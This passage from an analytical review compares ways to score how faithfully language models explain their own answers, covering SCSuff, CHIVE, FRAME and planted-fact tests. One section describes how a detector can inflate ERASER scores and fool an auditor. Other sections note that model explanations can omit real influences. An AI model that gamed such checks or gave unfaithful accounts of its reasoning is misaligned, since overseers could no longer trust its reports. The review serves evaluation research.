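SCSuff compares the two distributions using a measure from information theory. One common such measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p ln(p/q), where p is the original probability of each output and q is its average over the alternatives. It is zero when the distributions are the same. In the film example, it is almost zero when the average is 0.92 and about 0.25 nats when the average is 0.61.

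SCSuff's main advantage over earlier tests is that nobody has to guess in advance what the explanation might have left out. Targeted tests such as the Counterfactual Test insert a chosen word or hint, so they can't detect an influence that nobody thought to insert. Nguyen and colleagues report that SCSuff agrees with targeted tests where both apply.

### Are explanations really insufficient?

Nguyen and colleagues found that language models' explanations are generally insufficient. A sufficient explanation has to cover everything that could change the output among the inputs considered, which few short explanations could do. An incomplete explanation can still be useful. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), every model's self-explanations helped other models predict its behaviour, raising their accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. The best models' explanations corrected about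 a third of the wrong predictions.

SCSuff was also only weakly correlated with model size, accuracy and uncertainty about the answer. An earlier abstract of the paper, under the title *Sufficiency is Relative*, called it "uncorrelated" with all three. Other studies have found stronger links with size. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), models explained an answer by rewriting the input so that the answer would change. The Spearman correlation between a model's size and how often its rewrites changed the answer was 0.87, and each doubling in size raised that rate by about 12 percentage points. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* found that weak models explain themselves badly, but that beyond a modest level of ability, size no longer reliably predicts how well models explain themselves.

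These results may not conflict, because the tests measure different abilities. A larger model could be better at rewriting a text to get a different answer without being better at listing everything its first answer depended on.

### The model chooses its own test

The obvious objection to SCSuff is that a model may write only inputs that suit its explanation, just as someone who thinks good acting makes a good film may not think of a well-acted bad one. This would usually make scores too high, which is why Nguyen and colleagues describe the setting as favourable to the model. Failure on inputs the model chose itself is therefore fairly convincing evidence against an explanation, and much stronger than the evidence a pass gives in its favour.

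An explanation could pass SCSuff even if it omits something that influenced the model's decision. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, a model explained its decision in a traffic dilemma, but when the researchers swapped the pedestrians' genders, it chose to swerve, contrary to its explanation. If the explanation doesn't mention gender, the model might keep the genders the same in every alternative it writes, so SCSuff would miss their influence.

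An explanation can also score too low because of a fault in the test, for example if a model writes a review that is supposed to praise the acting but doesn't really do so. Models may not be good at this kind of task. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) asked models to change an input so that their own answers would change. Their changes tended to work but were too large to be informative, and smaller changes were less likely to work. The models did not try to predict their own behaviour unless told to, and telling them to didn't help significantly. Someone could at least read SCSuff's alternatives and discard those that don't fit the explanation.

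Another solution is to have a different model design the test. In CHIVE, a procedure from Anthropic, an investigator model looks for unexpected behaviour in another model's responses. It then runs 5 to 15 experiments to find the cause, each time editing the prompt and measuring how often the behaviour occurs. A separate judge decides how well the experiments support the resulting explanation. The investigator also has blind spots, but they may differ from those of the model being explained.

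### Probabilities and cost

Both scores depend on the model's probabilities, which may be badly calibrated, meaning that answers given with 90% confidence are not right 90% of the time. This matters less here because the aim is to describe the model's behaviour, not to find the right answer. But the size of a PEX score depends on how confident a model tends to be. Halving all of a model's log-odds would change probabilities of 0.6 and 0.9 to 0.55 and 0.75. Its answers would stay the same, but the weight of evidence would fall from 1.79 to 0.90. The sign of a PEX score is therefore easier to compare between models than its size, and a fixed threshold such as 2 can be misleading.

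If a company hides its model's probabilities, researchers can estimate them by asking the model the same question many times, but this works badly for PEX when the model is nearly certain. If an answer's true probability is 0.999, there is about a 90% chance that 100 runs will all give that answer, which makes the estimated odds infinite. Comparing how often each answer occurs, as CHIVE does with behaviours, avoids the problem. *The Sufficiency-Conciseness Trade-off in LLM Self-Explanation from an Information Bottleneck Perspective* (2026) also tests sufficiency from outputs alone so that it can cover proprietary models.

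Once the model is ready, PEX needs only two runs per explanation, one with the explanation and one without. SCSuff needs 42 if it uses 20 alternatives and writes each separately: one to answer, one to explain, 20 to write the alternatives and 20 to answer them. If the probabilities are hidden and each of the 21 inputs needs 100 answers, the total is over 2,100 runs.

Researchers with access to the model's internals may be able to avoid some of this computation. Nguyen and colleagues used the model's hidden states (the numbers it computes internally) at the final token to predict which explanations would get the highest and lowest SCSuff scores. Such a predictor could flag the lowest-scoring explanations without generating any alternatives, but researchers would first have to run the full procedure on enough cases to train it.

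## How can a score be checked when there is no correct explanation?

Scores that use no reference can disagree about the same explanations. In Jiang and colleagues' comparison of four language models, RORA ranked GPT-4's explanations first and REV ranked them third. People also ranked them first, but that supports RORA only if people can recognise a good explanation. Nobody has a list of correctly scored explanations to check the scores against, so researchers have to test them indirectly.

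### Agreement with human ratings

REV's developers and the e-ViL study both compared scores with people's ratings. Yao, Wang and Li (2022), in *Counterfactually Evaluating Explanations in Recommender Systems*, did the same for a score they call counterfactual proximity. It applies to explanations of the form "we recommend this film because you watched these three". To compute it, they delete the three films from the user's history, retrain the recommender and calculate

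proximity = highest score of any other film − score of the recommended film.

If the recommended film now scores 0.70 and the highest-scoring alternative scores 0.75, the proximity is 0.05. A positive value means the recommended film no longer ranks first, so the recommendation depended on the three films. A faster version updates only the recommender's representation of the user.

The researchers recruited 400 people online and excluded 16 after quality checks. Participants imagined that they had watched nine popular films, then saw a recommendation with three of the nine as its explanation. They rated 12 such explanations from 1 to 5 on seven qualities. These are the correlations between each score and the average ratings for three of those qualities:

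| Score | Helps me understand why you recommend this film | Convinces me to watch it | Helps me understand how the system works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual proximity | 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| Faster version | 0.42 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| Similarity of the films in the recommender | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| Overlap in genre | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.46 |

Counterfactual proximity beat both simpler scores on six of the seven qualities. But each correlation is based on only 12 explanations, and none exceeds the threshold of about 0.58 for statistical significance at the 5% level with a sample that small.

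Yao and colleagues also report that people preferred the explanation with the highest proximity to the one with the lowest, by 4.12 to 3.57 on the first question. That difference is highly significant, but because the test compared only two explanations, even hundreds of raters can't establish that high proximity generally goes with better explanations.

The last column of the table shows that participants felt they understood the system when the films shared a genre, and several said so in their comments. The recommender had learned only from users' ratings and had no information about genres, so participants were giving high marks to a false idea of how it worked.

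Human ratings may not even show which explanations are useful. In *Human Ratings Do Not Reflect Downstream Utility*, Kunz, Jirénius and colleagues (2022) trained two versions of GPT-2 to explain the answer options in ECQA, the set of common-sense questions used to test REV. One learned only to explain, while the other also learned to judge whether an option was right. A BERT classifier then read each question and option with the explanation and chose an answer. Three of the researchers rated explanations for 200 examples.

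| Source of the explanations | Rated factually correct | Rated as valid reasoning | BERT's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanations | – | – | 33.8% |
| GPT-2 that only explains | 44.3% | 28.5% | 46.0% |
| GPT-2 that also answers | 33.3% | 10.7% | 46.8% |
| People | 59.3% | 49.0% | 94.5% |

The first GPT-2 gave valid reasons almost three times as often as the second, but its explanations were no more useful to BERT. Kunz and colleagues suspect that invented details can supply helpful hints. One question asks how an archaeologist felt on seeing artefacts he knew were fake, and one of the wrong options is "painful memories". The second GPT-2's explanation was "A person who is in fear of being embarrassed is called a bad person." This is nonsense, but the word "embarrassed" may point BERT towards a better option.

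The paper's title is a little too strong for these results, since human explanations scored highest on both validity and usefulness. Some of the human explanations state that an option is incorrect, so leakage probably accounts for part of the 94.5%. The comparison also includes only two small generators, and an explanation that helps BERT need not be faithful to the model that generated it.

The three raters knew the task well but also disagreed with one another. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, their agreement about the validity of the human explanations was 0.18 on ECQA and −0.06 on e-SNLI. We can't expect a score to match human judgement closely when raters disagree this much.

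### Language models as judges

A language model can rate thousands of explanations for little money, but its ratings need checking as much as the score does. In Marinov's test, described earlier, G-Eval's ratings barely differed between explanations of right and wrong verdicts.

Better judges would probably do better on that task. But a judge that reads only the input, the answer and the explanation has no more information than a human reader about how the explained model reached its answer. Agreement with such a judge shows, at best, that a score tracks plausibility. To assess faithfulness, the judge also needs evidence of how the model behaves, such as the results of the prompt-editing experiments that CHIVE's judge receives.

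### Planting the reason

*A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (2022) starts from the observation that faithfulness scores may disagree, and proposes a way to choose between them. A score's diagnosticity is the probability that it gives the more faithful of two explanations the higher value. With n pairs, the estimate is

D = (number of pairs in which the more faithful explanation scores higher) / n.

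A score can be tested on pairs of explanations where we already know which one is more faithful. According to Zhao and Aletras, the 2022 study used random importance values as the unfaithful explanations and found ERASER's sufficiency and comprehensiveness more diagnostic than the other scores it tested. In Zhao and Aletras's own experiments, described earlier, the real explanation did better on these two scores less than 40% of the time. However, the "faithful" explanation in each pair comes from a method that may itself be wrong. Random values also have no equivalent in free text, since a random string of words isn't an explanation.

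Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, solve both problems by controlling the reason for the model's answer. They make two copies of a language model and change one fact in each. If one copy now has Berlin as the capital of France and the other has London, both should answer "no" when asked whether Paris is the capital. "Berlin is the capital of France" is then a faithful explanation for the first copy and an unfaithful one for the second. Since the Berlin and London explanations are both false, a judge who sees only the text can't tell which one is faithful to a given copy.

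The main experiments plant the fact by adding it to the prompt, while an alternative method, MEMIT, changes the model's weights. The facts concern four kinds of task: checking a claim, completing an analogy, counting objects and answering questions that take several steps. In one counting question, the model has to say how many of "countertop", "grape" and "kiwifruit" are fruits. An ordinary model answers two, counting the grape and the kiwifruit. A copy altered to class countertops as fruit and grapes as furniture also answers two, but it counts the countertop and the kiwifruit.

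They tested seven scores on Qwen 2.5 (seven billion parameters) and Gemma 2 (nine billion). Three of the scores appeared earlier: the Counterfactual Test with random insertions, simulatability and CC-SHAP. The other four alter the model's chain of thought by cutting it short, adding mistakes, paraphrasing it or replacing it with dots, and then check whether the answer changes. All seven often failed to beat a random baseline. Scores on a continuous scale did better than those that only pass or fail an explanation.

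Ties may account for some of that difference, because the formula counts a tie as a failure. If a pass-or-fail test gives the two explanations different results in only 20% of pairs, its diagnosticity can't exceed 0.20, even if it ranks all of those pairs correctly. The Counterfactual Test is especially prone to ties, because neither "Berlin is the capital" nor "London is the capital" would normally mention the inserted word.

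The method works only if the planted fact determines the answer. A model told that Berlin is the capital of France could still answer partly from what it learned in training. In the analogy task, one explanation can be faithful to both copies, as Zaman and Srivastava acknowledge. They also wrote the explanations for the main experiments to highlight the planted difference, which should make the choice easier than it would be with a model's own rambling explanations. Failure on such clear cases is therefore strong evidence against a score, while success would be weaker evidence for it.

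### Requirements that any score should meet

We can also test a score in cases where we know roughly how it should behave. *FRAME* sets three requirements for simulatability scores. A score should be highest when the "explanation" is just the predicted label. It should change when the label's meaning changes, but not when only the wording does. It should not depend on how well the explained model performs its task.

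The researchers tested four versions that differ only in the proxy. The second version in the table below is the kind used in RQ, and the third is close to the one in LAS. These are the results on e-SNLI, in percentage points:

| Proxy | Gain from the label | Change after rewording | Change after altering the meaning | Gap between right and wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The explained model itself | −7.3 | 11.8 | 12.5 | 6.8 |
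| Pretrained, then taught the correct labels | −1.7 | 6.1 | 40.5 | 20.2 |
| Pretrained, then taught the model's predictions | 9.1 | 0.0 | 5.2 | 33.0 |
| Not pretrained, taught the model's predictions | 54.8 | 0.1 | 40.8 | 1.9 |

The first and third columns should be high, and the second and fourth low. Using the explained model as its own proxy fails badly because it already predicts its own output perfectly, so an explanation can only make its predictions worse. The version close to LAS is unaffected by harmless rewording, but changes in meaning also have little effect on it. Its score for the same kind of explanation differs by 33 points depending on whether the explained model was right. A pretrained proxy can often work out the correct answer alone, so the label adds little information when the explained model is right and much more when it is wrong.

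*FRAME* recommends the last version, in which the proxy starts from random weights and so has no outside knowledge. This version did best on the first and third requirements on all three datasets. On CoS-E, though, the proxy trained on the correct labels responded much more strongly to changes in meaning (83.1 points against 26.2 in one edition of the dataset).

The gain of 54.8 points is less impressive than it looks, because a proxy that does badly without help has more room to improve. A small study with human proxies has the same problem. Five people predicted a model's answers to 50 questions, first in plain English and then in a cipher that shifts every letter by one, turning "hello" into "ifmmp". The cipher was meant to stop them using what they already knew. With it, the gain from seeing the label rose from 51.6 to 71.6 points, which would be expected if people couldn't read the questions.

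A larger problem is that the first requirement gives the highest score to a restated answer. REV is designed to score such explanations near zero, so the requirement would count REV's main strength as a fault. The paper concedes that the bare label gives very little information about a model's reasoning and that this kind of score can't capture faithfulness by itself. The other two requirements are more widely useful, since any score should respond to meaning and ignore wording.

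### Raising a score without changing the explanations

*Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023) tests whether someone can raise a score without improving the explanation. Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being useful once people optimise for it.

Hsia and colleagues targeted ERASER's comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores. Both depend on the model's response to incomplete texts, which are easy to tell apart from complete ones. The researchers trained a detector to recognise whether a text was complete, contained only the highlighted words or contained everything else, and placed it in front of an ordinary classifier. The classifier handles complete texts as usual. The system outputs full confidence in the predicted label for the highlighted words alone and zero confidence in it for the remaining words.

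In the film review, the praise of the acting has a comprehensiveness of 0.92 − 0.81 = 0.11. With a perfect detector, the 0.81 becomes 0 and comprehensiveness rises to 0.92, even though the highlight and the prediction for the full review stay the same.

The experiment used BERT, with the most important 10% of tokens as the highlight. Comprehensiveness changed as follows on a set of film reviews and on BoolQ:

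| Source of the highlights | Film reviews, before | After | BoolQ, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.18 | 0.89 | 0.05 | 0.59 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 | 0.03 | 0.73 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 | 0.09 | 0.73 |
| Random words | 0.01 | 0.65 | 0.01 | 0.65 |

Random highlights with the detector scored far above LIME's highlights without it. The random results are identical on the two datasets, which may be a copying error. Sufficiency, with its sign reversed so that higher is better, rose by an average of 0.05 on the film reviews and 0.20 on BoolQ. It had less room to rise on the film reviews because the classifier was already confident when given only the highlighted words.

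The inflated scores are accurate in a narrow sense, since deleting the highlighted words does change the new system's output. But that change doesn't show how the system treats complete reviews. The experiment shows that a dishonest developer could fool an auditor who relied on these scores. It doesn't measure how often the scores mislead when nobody is cheating.

EVAL-X uses a separate model, trained on randomly masked texts, to predict the label from the highlight alone. It is meant to catch highlights that encode the label, for example by marking a full stop in every positive review and a comma in every negative one. Hsia and colleagues report that two simple coding schemes still achieved the best possible scores.

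### When a score becomes a training target

Training can exploit a score's weaknesses even when nobody intends it. *Are Rationales Necessary and Sufficient?* (Wang, Miao and colleagues, 2026) used two scores to choose training data for small models that detect misinformation. The researchers collected 316,000 fact-checked claims and had three larger Qwen3 models judge each one and explain the verdict step by step. They selected 200,000 of the resulting 948,000 explanations, choosing ones with correct verdicts and high scores.

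Both scores start from the effect of deleting one step:

Δ = ln p(verdict | claim, all steps) − ln p(verdict | claim, all steps but one).

These probabilities come from a small model that reads the explanation, so Δ measures a step's influence on a reader and not on the model that wrote it. The self-attribution score is then

necessity × (1 − sufficiency).

Necessity is the average Δ (set to zero if negative) multiplied by the share of steps that don't lower the probability of the verdict. Sufficiency is ln p(verdict | claim, best three steps) − ln p(verdict | claim, all steps).

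Because of the minus sign, sufficiency lowers an explanation's score. Suppose two explanations each have a necessity of 0.2, and each gives the verdict a probability of 0.90 when used in full. If the best three steps of the first give 0.95, its score is 0.2 × (1 − 0.054) = 0.189. If the best three steps of the second give only 0.45, its score is 0.2 × (1 + 0.693) = 0.339. Wang and colleagues want to discourage padding, reasoning that if three steps are enough, the rest are redundant. But explanations then score higher when their strongest steps are not sufficient, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's title.

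The mutual-attribution score groups the steps into types of check, such as checking the source, and is meant to reward types that are both influential and common among the explanations of a claim. For K explanations, the value of a type is

−(1/K) Σ ln(1 + e^(−Δ)),

summed over the explanations that contain it. An explanation's score is the total for all its types. As printed, the formula does the opposite of what the paper intends, because every term is negative. With K = 3 and Δ = 0.5, a type that occurs in one explanation is worth −0.158, and a type that occurs in all three is worth −0.474. Adding another type of check can only lower an explanation's total. The software may use a different version.

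The selected data still produced better detectors. These are the accuracies of a model with four billion parameters, averaged here over the paper's four test sets:

| Training data | Examples | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations selected by the two scores | 200,000 | 83.1% |
| One generator's explanations with correct verdicts | 202,000 | 78.8% |
| All explanations with correct verdicts | 598,000 | 75.8% |
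| Verdicts without explanations | 316,000 | 58.3% |

The paper's headline improvement of 22.97% is measured against untrained models told to reason step by step, so most of it could come from training of any kind. Selecting explanations by score added 7.3 points over using every explanation with a correct verdict. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the gain was 4.4 points. The table's second row comes from the generator Qwen3-32B. The largest set did worse than the smaller one from a single generator, so a fairer comparison would use 200,000 explanations drawn at random from all three generators.

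Accuracy is an independent check on the scores because the correct verdicts came from fact-checkers. Its rise suggests that selecting explanations by score produced useful training material. It is much less clear whether the explanations improved. Qwen3-235B, acting as judge, rated them from 1 to 5 for how misleading (lower is better), informative and readable they were. On one test set, the four-billion-parameter model received 2.13, 3.69 and 4.21, slightly better on all three than Qwen3-32B, which received 2.30, 3.67 and 4.05. But there are no ratings for the same small model before training, or after training on unselected explanations, so the effect of the selection can't be determined from these results. Qwen3-235B had also written about a third of the candidate explanations and may have given higher ratings to a style like its own.

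One of the paper's sample explanations shows that a model can judge a claim correctly and still explain its judgment poorly. The claim is a news article about coral bleaching, which says that 62.9% of the world's reefs are suffering, close to the record of 65.7% set in 2017. The trained model judged the article real, apparently correctly. One reason it gave was that the article "Uses accurate statistics from 2016–2017", but the 62.9% figure must be more recent, since the article compares it with the 2017 record.
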